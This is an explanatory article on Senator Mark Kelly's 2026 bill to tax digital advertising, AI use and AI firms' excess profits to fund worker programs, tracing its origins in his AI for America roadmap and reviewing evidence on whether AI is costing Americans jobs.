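# The Make AI Work for Americans Act: Senator Mark Kelly's 2026 bill to tax technology companies and support workers

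## What is the Make AI Work for Americans Act?

The Make AI Work for Americans Act is a United States Senate bill that would place three new taxes on large technology companies and spend the proceeds on workers. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced it on September 24, 2026. The bill would tax digital advertising, the use of artificial intelligence (AI) and unusually high profits at AI firms. The money would go into a new federal account, the AI Horizon Fund, which would pay for job training, paid service work, help for small businesses and higher unemployment benefits. None of the taxes is in force.

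Before entering politics, Kelly flew combat missions for the Navy in the 1991 Gulf War and four Space Shuttle missions for NASA, two of them as commander. He won John McCain's former Senate seat in a 2020 special election and a full term in 2022. Allison Mollenkamp, in Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), calls him a "much-discussed 2028 presidential hopeful" and notes that Democrats were still trying to settle on a position on AI before the midterm elections. The bill came 40 days before those elections, so it was also Kelly's attempt to give the party a position.

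### Three taxes and a fund

The bill aims to make the companies benefiting most from AI "pay their fair share and invest in American workers", according to Senator Mark Kelly's press release, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Kelly chose three of the many options lawmakers have for taxing AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists local, state and federal options, from water fees on data centers to a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write.

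Two of Kelly's proposed taxes fit the usual meaning of an excise tax, which is a tax on a particular product, service or activity rather than on income in general. One familiar example is the federal gasoline tax, which Congress set at 18.4 cents a gallon in 1993. Fuel companies pay it to the government, and drivers pay for it at the pump. Kelly's digital advertising tax would apply to a company's revenue from online ads, so a company could owe it even in a year without a profit. His AI-usage tax would depend on the amount of data generated. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, pointed out that the bill sets a tax rate for "computational processing" and then defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data.

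The excess profits tax would apply to the part of an AI firm's profit above a level that the law defines as normal, so a firm that loses money would presumably owe nothing under it. Roll Call reported that the three taxes would fall on the largest technology companies, but it gave no rates or specific size threshold.

All three would pay into the AI Horizon Fund, which Senator Mark Kelly describes as a "dedicated federal trust fund". A federal trust fund is a Treasury account to which a law assigns particular receipts for particular purposes. The best-known examples are the Social Security trust funds and the Highway Trust Fund, which receives nearly all of the gasoline tax. The government owns the money, and a later Congress can change the purposes, cut the taxes or close the account, whereas the trustee of a private trust holds property for someone else's benefit and generally cannot rewrite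 the terms. The money therefore has much less protection than the word "trust" suggests, though Congress would have to pass another law before it could spend Kelly's AI taxes on something unrelated.

The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, presumably because new taxes take time to bring in money. Roll Call describes this sum as an appropriation, which is the legal permission the Constitution requires before the government can spend Treasury money. If that is right, the bill itself would provide the $30 billion. Congress often passes laws that only authorize a program and leave the money to a later spending bill, which may provide less than the authorized amount or nothing.

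The fund would have to repay the $30 billion over time. In effect, general taxpayers would lend the money, and AI tax revenue used for repayment would not be available for the worker programs. The debt would hardly matter if the taxes raised far more than $30 billion within a few years, but it could strain the fund for a long time if they raised only a few billion a year. Roll Call asked Kelly's office how much the taxes might raise annually and got no immediate answer, so the $30 billion is the only dollar figure in its account of the bill.

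A council of AI experts, with members from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the fund. According to bill text quoted by Roll Call, the fund is meant to "expand economic security, quality jobs, and community benefits" while reducing the harms of wider AI use. One grant program would support what the bill calls "paid service-to-career pathways", which are paid service positions that lead to jobs where human judgment, trust or physical presence matters. Other money would support entrepreneurs and small businesses. Unemployment benefits would rise to at least 75 percent of a worker's earlier wage for 26 weeks, unless the law set a lower cap.

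Local coverage described the bill somewhat more broadly. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*, a report for the Phoenix radio station KTAR, presents it as AI regulation and adds that the fund would pay for infrastructure to meet growing power and water needs. Both points fit Kelly's earlier plan, AI for America, better than they fit the bill. That policy roadmap, published on September 17, 2025, first proposed the AI Horizon Fund, and Kelly's *Kelly Releases AI for America* presented it as an answer to the question of "how to pay for it". Roll Call places the recommendations on clean energy and the electricity grid in that broader plan. It also mentions nothing in the bill that would restrict what AI firms may build or require them to test their systems. As reported, the bill would tax companies and fund programs, so "regulation" describes it only loosely.

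### The floor speech of September 22

The looseness probably comes from Kelly's speech. He announced the bill on the Senate floor on September 22, two days before he introduced it, and spent much of the roughly five-minute speech arguing for government action on AI in general. Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech* (2026), a post on a liberal political site, reproduces long passages of it.

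Kelly began by describing the launch pad. Flying the shuttle, he said, "is not one dangerous moment. It's continuous." A pilot may be dealing with a cooling problem and an electrical failure at once while mission control reports something that contradicts the instruments. The pilot has to identify which information matters, work through the numbers and pay attention when an alarm goes off.

Kelly then applied the comparison to Washington, saying, "Nobody is steering the ship." He said that people in the AI industry were discussing catastrophe, and the chance that AI would "kill us all by the end of the decade", while the White House lobbied against regulation. By his account, President Trump had called Americans' fears a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" and had said that the country needed no new guardrails. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said that Congress was not qualified to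 write them and wanted a summit someday. Meanwhile, Congress would take a seven-week recess. When a crew sees the master alarm flashing, Kelly said, "You don't form a committee." These summaries of Trump's and Johnson's remarks come from a political opponent speaking six weeks before an election, so they may not be neutral.

Kelly's most frightening passage is about AI that kills people, but the bill he then announced is about jobs. A tax on advertising revenue would do little to make an AI system safer. A tax on AI use might slow adoption slightly by raising its price, but that is a very indirect way to prevent a disaster. Kelly linked the two subjects mostly through leadership, arguing that officials who ignore warnings about one are also ignoring warnings about the other.

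Kelly gave two reasons for the taxes. The first is that AI companies are "getting rich off of a technology trained on the wealth of humanity's ..." and ought to return some of that wealth. The second is the harm AI could do to workers. O'Sullivan quotes him on Arizonans who wake up wondering whether "today's the day their job just gets automated away", and the fund would support people in that position. The first reason does not depend on anyone losing a job, and taken alone it would seem to favor paying everybody, since nearly everybody's writing and work went into the training data. The second supports directing the money to workers, as the bill does, but its strength depends on how many jobs AI eliminates.

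### What introduction achieved

Kelly introduced the bill on Thursday, September 24. Any senator can introduce a bill on almost any subject when the Senate is in session, without anyone else's agreement. Other senators can co-sponsor it that day or later. Co-sponsorship commits them to very little, but it is the earliest public measure of support in the Senate. Roll Call reported that Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors as of September 25.

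The U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), a bill on AI standards, shows what a bill's record usually looks like. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on February 26, 2026, with Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican Marsha Blackburn as co-sponsors. The Senate "read" the bill twice, a formality in which nobody reads the text aloud, and referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The front page lists the bill's number, sponsors, committee and official title, a descriptive phrase that begins "To establish artificial intelligence standards".

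Roll Call did not give the number, official title or committee of Kelly's bill, and these remain unconfirmed. "Make AI Work for Americans Act" looks like a short title, the name a sponsor picks for public use. Targeted News Service, which tracks bills, lists the legislation as the "Artificial Intelligence Horizon Fund". The bill will probably go to the Finance Committee, because the Senate normally refers a bill to the committee that handles its main subject, and Finance handles taxes. However, the bill's training programs touch subjects that belong to other committees.

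The lack of co-sponsors is a weak sign by itself, because some senators collect names before they introduce a bill and others recruit afterward. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced his own plan to share the gains of AI in June, and Roll Call reported that it still had no co-sponsors three months later. Kelly did have backing outside the Senate. On the day he introduced the bill, his office published *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), with statements from union leaders, former officials and a former president of Microsoft. He had therefore asked people for support before that Thursday, but it is unknown whether he had asked other senators.

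Introducing the bill turned a plan into a specific text. The 2025 roadmap could leave open what counts as AI use or who sits on a council, but a bill has to define such things. Critics can then test the definitions, as Leahey did with the 10-kilobyte unit within two weeks. On October 13, Targeted News Service reported that the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, had analyzed the bill. The service routinely summarizes bills after they are introduced, so the analysis may be only a summary.

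Introducing a bill does not by itself bring a hearing or a vote, or require any company to pay anything. Most bills go no further. Ten days before Kelly introduced his, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had already introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow.

The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House of Representatives, so the Senate could not pass Kelly's text and send it to the House. Supporters would need a House member to introduce a version there, or would have to attach the taxes to a revenue bill that the House had already passed. The bill will also lapse if it has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a little over three months after Kelly introduced it. Kelly could then introduce it again in the next Congress,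 with a new number and a new list of co-sponsors.

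## How did the bill grow out of Kelly's earlier plans for AI and workers?

Kelly proposed the AI Horizon Fund a year and a week before he introduced the bill. His 2025 roadmap, AI for America, covered electricity, water and public trust in AI as well as workers, but it gave no tax rates or dollar amounts for the fund. Over the following year, Kelly took up parts of the roadmap in separate bills and letters. The fund in the September 2026 bill was narrower than the one he first described, but the bill was much more specific about money.

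### AI for America

*AI for America*, a policy roadmap from Senator Mark Kelly's office, says that few AI roadmaps explain who will keep paying for their ideas. Kelly proposed a federal fund that leading AI companies would pay into. He presented the payments as good for the companies themselves, which need skilled workers, reliable electricity and public support to keep growing. At an Axios conference that month, he called the arrangement a "private-public partnership" and cited the CHIPS and Science Act as an earlier success, according to *Kelly Discusses his New AI for America Roadmap*, also from his office. The CHIPS Act is an odd precedent for a fund that companies pay into, because under it the government pays companies to build chip factories in the United States.

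Kelly was less clear about which companies he meant. The roadmap describes them in one passage as the big companies "developing and deploying AI" and in another as the "biggest frontier companies", a term for the firms that build the most advanced models. A big bank that runs its customer service on AI would fall into the first group but not the second.

He was also tentative about how to raise the money. The roadmap lists three possible bases for payments: large-scale use of public resources such as power, water and land; profits from AI-powered digital advertising tools; and "AI-based revenue windfalls". Kelly called the list a starting point for conversation. He also suggested that some of the first money could come from federal programs that had outlived their purpose, without naming any.

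Reporters filled in the plan's missing details differently. *In the News*, a collection of coverage from Senator Mark Kelly's office, includes an Arizona Republic story about a new tax on AI companies' revenues, a HuffPost story about several possible "fees or taxes", and a Sherwood News story about a shared fund that the top AI companies would all pay into. Kelly was counting on big technology companies' "enormous profits", but Puck's reporter objected that few of them, apart from chipmakers like Nvidia, were making a profit from AI at the time. Axios saw no clear path to enacting the plan soon.

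Kelly was firmer about how the fund would spend its money. He wanted mandatory spending, meaning a standing law would provide the money without a yearly vote in Congress. Social Security is funded this way, while most federal job training depends on annual spending bills. Without mandatory spending, Congress can collect a tax for a purpose and then decline to spend all of it, as it did for years with the Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund. Kelly also wanted to protect the fund from short-term political and business pressure, but he did not explain how.

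The roadmap makes six recommendations for workers:

- **Training.** Companies, unions and colleges would design courses together for particular industries, and the fund would support more youth apprenticeships. The jobs would not all be in AI. One example is building the energy infrastructure that data centers need.
- **Manufacturing.** Kelly wanted more short courses like the 10-day Quick Start program at Arizona's Maricopa community colleges, which prepares people for semiconductor jobs.
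- **Credentials.** Training programs would share curricula and tests, so that an employer in Georgia could trust a certificate from Arizona.
- **AI literacy.** Congress would require public job centers and state labor agencies to teach it. Kelly also wanted to expand individual training accounts, which pay for an eligible worker's courses.
- **Displaced workers.** An "AI economic adjustment program" would include more generous unemployment insurance.
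- **Data.** The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that measures employment and wages, would collect more information on AI use, skills gaps, retraining and job losses.

In his recommendation on displaced workers, Kelly said that Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for people who lost jobs to foreign competition, had "too often failed workers" and lacked money. He wanted a program that could help before a major disruption as well as after it. Elsewhere in the chapter, he called for more notice of job losses, limits on intrusive surveillance and automated management at work, and possibly rethinking the working week if AI raises productivity.

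Kelly wanted AI companies to pay for the power and grid upgrades that their data centers need, so that households would not face higher bills. To build public trust, he wanted rigorous testing of new models before release, possibly by government agencies with money from the fund.

*Democrats pivot on AI*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation that criticizes the roadmap, treats it as part of a new Democratic strategy of taxing the AI industry to pay for workforce and infrastructure programs without regulating the models themselves. It suggests that court defeats may have encouraged the change, including a federal judge's decision to block a California law on election deepfakes. This description fits the fund well but the roadmap as a whole less well, because the roadmap's compulsory testing and limits on workplace surveillance would restrict what companies can do. The bill,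 as reported, contains neither measure, so it matches the description more closely than the roadmap does.

### From the power grid to labor statistics

On March 11, 2026, Kelly discussed the roadmap in a moderated conversation at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. According to Brookings' transcript, *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026), he said he wanted the plan to be "worker centric". He also described the roadmap's estimate of 12 million job transitions as a possible "12 million unemployed people", which is far more alarming, since many people change jobs without a long spell out of work.

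Yet when Kelly discussed the fund itself, he talked mostly about electricity. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, described the fund as a way to finance the infrastructure for large-scale AI with contributions from the companies that benefit. *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* (Urbach, 2026) similarly said that data center companies would put money into a pool that paid for grid improvements and extra capacity. Kelly said that companies were arriving in places with scarce resources and asking for as much energy as 50,000 homes use, which "doesn't go over very well in the desert."

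President Trump had persuaded the major technology companies to sign a "Rate Payer Protection Pledge" to supply their own power for data centers. Kelly had dismissed the pledge as a "handshake deal", and a fund with compulsory payments would have been his alternative. Six months before he introduced the bill, he was still presenting the AI Horizon Fund largely as a way to keep electricity bills down.

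At the American AI Festival, which the organization Seed AI held in 2026, Kelly previewed another approach to the same problem, a separate bill on data centers and the places that host them. Developers and communities would meet at the start of a project to work out what it meant for energy, water and jobs, according to *At American AI Festival, Kelly Previews New Legislation to Bring Communities in*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office. Developers would then make enforceable commitments to benefits such as local hiring, paying for infrastructure and keeping utility rates low. Kelly argued that this would help companies build faster, because communities that learn of a finished plan tend to fight it.

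Under that proposal, a developer would pay for the effects of its own project where it builds, whereas a national fund would collect from the whole industry and decide which grids to upgrade. The local approach ties payment more closely to the damage, although a small town may not get good terms from a very large company. The local approach also makes a national infrastructure fund less necessary, which may be why the AI Horizon Fund became a fund for workers. Kelly does not appear to have explained the change.

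Kelly pursued the roadmap's ideas about the workplace in a letter with Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican. They asked the Trump administration to build worker protections into federal AI policy, guidance and procurement, using principles from the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions. *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, published by Kelly's office, quotes their view that workers should know how their employer uses AI, what data it collects and how it reaches decisions. They also wanted workers to have some recourse when an automated system affects their assignments, evaluations or employment, and they asked for a place for unions in future policy talks.

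The administration could do much of this without Congress. The federal government buys a lot of software, so its purchasing terms can also influence products that private employers use. But the administration was pushing for rapid AI growth and had no obligation to act on the letter's requests.

In June 2026 came the Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act, or AI DATA Act, which Kelly introduced with two Indiana Republicans, Jim Banks and Todd Young. It took up the roadmap's recommendation on data. Kelly had already led a letter in April asking the senators who write spending bills to fund BLS research on AI and work, according to *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office. The bill would write three existing BLS surveys into law and update them to help measure the effects of AI and other new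 technology:

- The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey counts openings, hires, resignations and layoffs. It could show where hiring has slowed, though a layoff count alone does not reveal whether AI was the cause.
- The American Time Use Survey records how people divide their days among work, caregiving, education and other activities.
- The National Longitudinal Surveys follow the same people for years. They are the best of the three for finding out whether someone who loses a job recovers the lost earnings, but the answer takes a long time to arrive.

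The Census Bureau would also have to use its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to ask businesses every quarter for 10 years about their use of AI and its effects on their workforce. The Labor and Commerce departments would combine all this in an annual report, also for 10 years. Senator Mark Kelly's office explained in *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026) that some of the BLS surveys have no explicit basis in law, which leaves them vulnerable. Putting them in a statute would make it harder for an administration to drop them quietly, though Congress could still underfund them.

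An annual report is less than Kelly had asked for in the roadmap, where he wanted "real-time reporting" that could anticipate shifts in the job market. A yearly report will often describe changes that are already over, but it would still be a clear improvement on having no coordinated account.

"To get it right, we need the facts," Kelly said of the data bill. He introduced the tax bill about three months later, well before the new surveys could have produced results, so he chose the size and design of his programs without the evidence he was asking the government to collect. Waiting also has a drawback, since a program that Congress creates after a wave of layoffs will miss many of the people it is for.

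### What the bill kept and what it left out

The table compares the roadmap with the bill. The right-hand column relies mainly on the account in Roll Call.

| | AI for America (2025) | The bill (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | The biggest frontier companies, perhaps also large users of AI | The largest technology companies |
| Charge on resources or use | Large-scale use of power, water and land | AI use, measured by data generated |
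| Charge on advertising | Profits from AI-powered ad tools | Revenue from digital advertising |
| Charge on windfalls | "AI-based revenue windfalls" | Excess profits of AI firms |
| Starting money | Possibly funds from outdated programs | $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid |
| Unemployment benefits | "More generous" | At least 75 percent of earlier wages for 26 weeks |
| Paid service jobs | No program | A grant program |
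| New businesses | One option for displaced workers | Programs for entrepreneurs and small businesses |
| Power and water | A main purpose of the fund | No program reported |
| Safety testing | Suggested, with support from the fund | No requirement reported |

The financing changed most. All three of the bill's taxes have earlier versions in the roadmap, but Kelly changed what each would be based on. He based the advertising tax on revenue instead of profits and dropped the requirement that AI power the ads. This makes the tax easier to administer, because nobody has to work out how much of an advertising profit came from AI, but it also makes the tax less related to AI. He changed the basis of the windfall tax from revenue to profit.

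The AI-usage tax changed the most from Kelly's earlier plans. The roadmap's charge on electricity and water would have given companies a reason to use less of both, and more efficient chips would have reduced what they owed. The tax Kelly introduced is based on data, measured in the 10-kilobyte units that Leahey picked out, so a company would owe the same amount however much power it used to generate that data. That makes some sense if the money is for workers and not for the grid, but it removes the roadmap's environmental incentive.

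Several of the roadmap's proposals for workers survived in the bill. Roll Call's short account mentions few of the training programs, but supporters' statements that Senator Mark Kelly published with the bill give some idea of them. A Teamsters local in Arizona expected the fund to support apprenticeships, and Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, said the bill addressed AI literacy, workforce training and the needs of mid-career workers. These endorsements are weak evidence about the bill's detailed provisions, but they suggest that the roadmap's training agenda remains in some form.

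The bill's main addition to the roadmap is paid service work. The roadmap says only that "some tasks are uniquely human" and that policy should value them, an idea the bill turned into a grant program. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, described it as a major expansion of national service jobs that could help entry-level workers whom AI is squeezing out. The program addresses a problem the roadmap raised but did not solve, which is that training does little for a graduate if nobody is hiring beginners.

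It is unconfirmed whether the bill kept the roadmap's mandatory spending. A trust fund does not guarantee mandatory spending, and the $30 billion appropriation determines only the fund's initial money. If Congress had to approve later spending each year, the bill would lack one of the roadmap's main protections for workers.

Kelly's language also hardened. In 2025 he asked AI companies to be "good partners" and make a contribution. In the floor speech, as quoted by Blog for Arizona, he spoke of "holding the tech industries accountable". The change is partly election-season rhetoric, but the policy had also moved from a contribution that companies might have negotiated to a tax set by law.

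Much of what the tax bill omits went into other legislation. Besides the data bill and the planned bill on data centers, Kelly worked with Young on the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would prepare the National Security Agency to spot attacks on American AI early, according to *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office. *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act*, also from his office, describes a bill against deceptive chatbot design and mentions the Aging with AI Act, a bill for research on how AI tools affect older people. Kelly told the Brookings audience that he was considering using the next annual defense bill to address the roadmap's question about AI on the battlefield. The rules on workplace surveillance seem to have gone no further than the principles in the AFL-CIO letter, and no account of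 the tax bill mentions more notice for workers or a change to the working week.

At Brookings, Kelly had predicted bipartisan support for a bill on the challenges in his roadmap, MeriTalk reported. He got it for several smaller measures. Banks and Young joined the data bill, which would require little of companies beyond filling in a survey. The chatbot bill, which would restrict what companies can sell, was also bipartisan, so at least one Republican was willing to put some burden on the industry. The tax bill started without a partner from either party, so Republican opposition to taxes cannot fully explain why it had none.

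## Is AI already costing Americans their jobs?

AI is probably leaving some Americans without jobs, but the losses economists can measure are small. The best evidence concerns young people whom employers never hired. Nobody has found anything close to the mass unemployment that Kelly raised as a possibility at Brookings.

### Where the 12 million comes from

The roadmap says that the country "could see 12 million job transitions by 2030". Its endnote leads to *Generative AI and the future of work in America*, a July 2023 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. McKinsey estimated that 11.8 million people worked in occupations with shrinking demand and might need to move into a different line of work by 2030.

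AI is only one cause of those 12 million moves. McKinsey also counted the effects of other automation, federal spending on infrastructure and clean energy, an aging population, online shopping and remote work. It did not forecast total employment. Its researchers considered whether generative AI might wipe out jobs and wrote, "Our research does not lead us to that conclusion", though they could not rule out losses in the short term.

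The figure of 12 million is also not unusual. It comes to 1.5 million moves a year from 2022 to 2030. McKinsey counted 8.6 million from 2019 to 2022, or almost 2.9 million a year. A McKinsey (2024) newsletter described almost 12 million American transitions as "in line with the prepandemic norm". Kelly was therefore wrong to treat the figure as a possible count of the unemployed.

The forecast is also old. McKinsey expected the largest losses among clerks (1.6 million jobs), retail salespeople (830,000), administrative assistants (710,000) and cashiers (630,000), and it expected science and technology jobs to grow by 23 percent. The most discussed evidence since then concerns beginners in fields such as customer service and software development. Of those two fields, McKinsey expected only customer service to shrink.

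### The 19 percent gap for young workers

That evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then divided them into five groups.

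Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. So for every 100 young workers at the start, the more exposed occupations had 89 at the end, which is 19 percent less than the 110 in the others. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent.

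The gap has widened from 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. The economists' first conclusion is that they see no widespread job displacement from AI.

They also found that the gap comes from less hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the exposed occupations as elsewhere. In these data, a graduate applying for a first job that the employer has decided not to fill is therefore a more typical case than Kelly's Arizonan who wakes up afraid of losing a job that day. That graduate may have no past wages from which to calculate an unemployment benefit.

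One result points fairly directly to AI. The economists used data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Employment of young workers fell in the first group, with no similar pattern in the second. High interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously produce that difference.

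Other results are less favorable to the AI explanation. The table covers a smaller set of firms with records back to 2018 and shows how much worse young workers did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Each row adjusts for a different rival explanation.

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
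| Exposure to interest-rate increases | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Economists usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they treat it as clearly different from zero. The estimates in the first three rows easily meet that standard, and those in the last two do not. Education is hard to adjust for because it could be a rival explanation or part of how AI affects jobs. Graduate jobs may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is also good at the kind of formal knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove some of the effect the economists want to measure. They found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which lends some support to the second interpretation.

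Brynjolfsson and colleagues list two more problems. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. I would be surprised if AI explained none of the gap, but it could easily account for half the headline figure or less.

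### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Layoff announcements give a smaller and less reliable number. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers lay off or discharge for all reasons in an ordinary month.

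The count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, so it misses most of what the Stanford economists measured. Goldman's own model, which is meant to capture more than announced layoffs, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The bank sees job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August its analysts described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*), but in an October memo the bank said they had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

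AI is also creating work. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers has grown by 319,000 more jobs than the wider construction trend since 2022. Subtracting this figure from an estimate of jobs lost to AI would be a mistake, because it is an estimate against a trend and the work ends when the buildings are finished. A laid-off graphic designer is also unlikely to become an electrician quickly.

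The reasons companies give for job cuts are doubtful. An executive may blame AI to make cuts caused by weak sales look like modernization, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of upsetting staff. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoff announcements, recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. Business use of AI did not collapse over those five months, so the drop probably reflects a few large announcements and changes in what companies choose to say.

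The answer also depends on what counts as AI costing someone a job. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work, as Lichtenberg reported. A company that cuts its marketing department to pay for data centers has eliminated jobs because of AI, even if no AI system does the marketing.

### A weak job market with several possible causes

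Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000, and the government lowered its job figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, but only because about 178,000 people left the labor force.

The report offers little evidence about AI's effect on jobs. The survey's margin of error for a monthly change is more than 100,000 jobs, so a loss of 6,000 is indistinguishable from a small gain. The largest losses were in leisure and hospitality (31,000), transportation and warehousing (13,000) and government (12,000), where language models are not the obvious cause. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs with help from AI investment. Economists disagreed about whether the report was bad. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it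 "awesomely strong", arguing that an economy near full employment has few idle people left to hire.

Interest rates are the main alternative explanation. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the hiring slowdown to elevated rates and inflation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so either could explain a drop in tech hiring in late 2022. But adjusting for interest rates barely changed the Stanford results, and the gap for young workers kept widening long after rates peaked.

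A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

In the United States, too, AI cannot be the only reason employers are hiring less. In the ADP records, hiring rates have fallen since 2022 across all ages and levels of exposure to AI, and so have the rates at which people leave jobs. A general freeze like this hurts people looking for a first job most, and it may hurt graduates especially, because they enter the labor market later. But employers cut hiring of young workers more in the exposed occupations, which the general freeze does not easily explain.

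Even a good measure of exposure shows only what AI might do in an occupation, not which employers adopted it or what they would have done without it. Brookings describes research on AI and the labor market as "still in the first inning". The surveys in Kelly's AI DATA Act would supply some of the missing information.

### Fear has grown faster than measured losses

In an August 2026 Gallup poll, 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Roll Call cited the result in its story on Kelly's bill and noted that the worry was especially common among younger workers.

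Gallup (2026) interviewed about 1,200 adults by telephone from August 3 to 24, of whom about 507 had jobs. With so few workers, the 27 percent figure could be off by four points or more, though the rise over the year is probably real. The question was about technology in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of robots or self-checkout machines.

Twenty-seven percent of the whole workforce would be more than 40 million people, roughly 200 times Goldman's count of layoffs. The poll is good evidence that workers want protection, which helps explain why a senator would offer it before an election, but it doesn't reliably show how many need it now. Young workers may be worried because they have seen the hiring slowdown themselves, but news coverage may also have influenced them, as it has everyone else.

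### Should Congress act before the losses appear?

The best argument for acting early is that automation may destroy jobs in bursts. Briggs looked at decades of data on routine work, such as clerical and machine-operating jobs, and found that its share of employment held steady when the economy grew but fell in recessions. The share fell in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not return to its earlier level, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Across 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, employment fell an extra 4 percent over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

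Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, assuming it eventually raises productivity by 15 percent. If AI follows the earlier pattern, companies would make most of the cuts in the next recession, so an unemployment rate of 4 percent offers little reassurance. The cuts could also do lasting harm. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found displaced workers aged 35 and older were hurt most and that finding a job was taking about five weeks longer.

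A recession is a bad time to start building a program. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' computer systems could not quickly calculate a percentage of each worker's wage. Kelly's bill would require that kind of calculation. Support for preparing early extends well beyond his party's politicians. In July, sixteen Nobel laureates joined a call titled "We Must Act Now" to prepare for AI's economic effects, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

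The case for waiting rests mostly on how little is known about which workers AI will displace, and how many. McKinsey expected much of the change to affect cashiers and clerks, the Stanford economists found problems among beginners in exposed occupations, and Goldman is worried about displaced workers over 35. A training program designed for any one of these groups could miss the others. The forecasts also change quickly. In August 2025 Briggs and Dong estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of workers, within a range of 3 to 14 percent, and Briggs later raised the estimate to 9 percent with the same assumption about productivity.

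Waiting would also avoid spending a lot on a problem that might stay small. The bill's initial $30 billion comes to about $144,000 for each layoff in Goldman's count. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since that count leaves out people whom companies never hired and the fund would also serve others. But it shows roughly how large the program is relative to the documented layoffs.

The bill's paid service jobs for beginners would address the problem best supported by current evidence, so there is little reason to delay at least a modest program. The case for training people for particular occupations is much weaker until economists know which jobs are disappearing and which will last. Higher unemployment benefits are worth preparing early because states need time to update their systems, but Congress could have the increase take effect only when unemployment reaches a set level. Existing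 law already uses a roughly similar trigger to provide benefits for longer in states with high unemployment. Roll Call's account of Kelly's bill mentions no such trigger.

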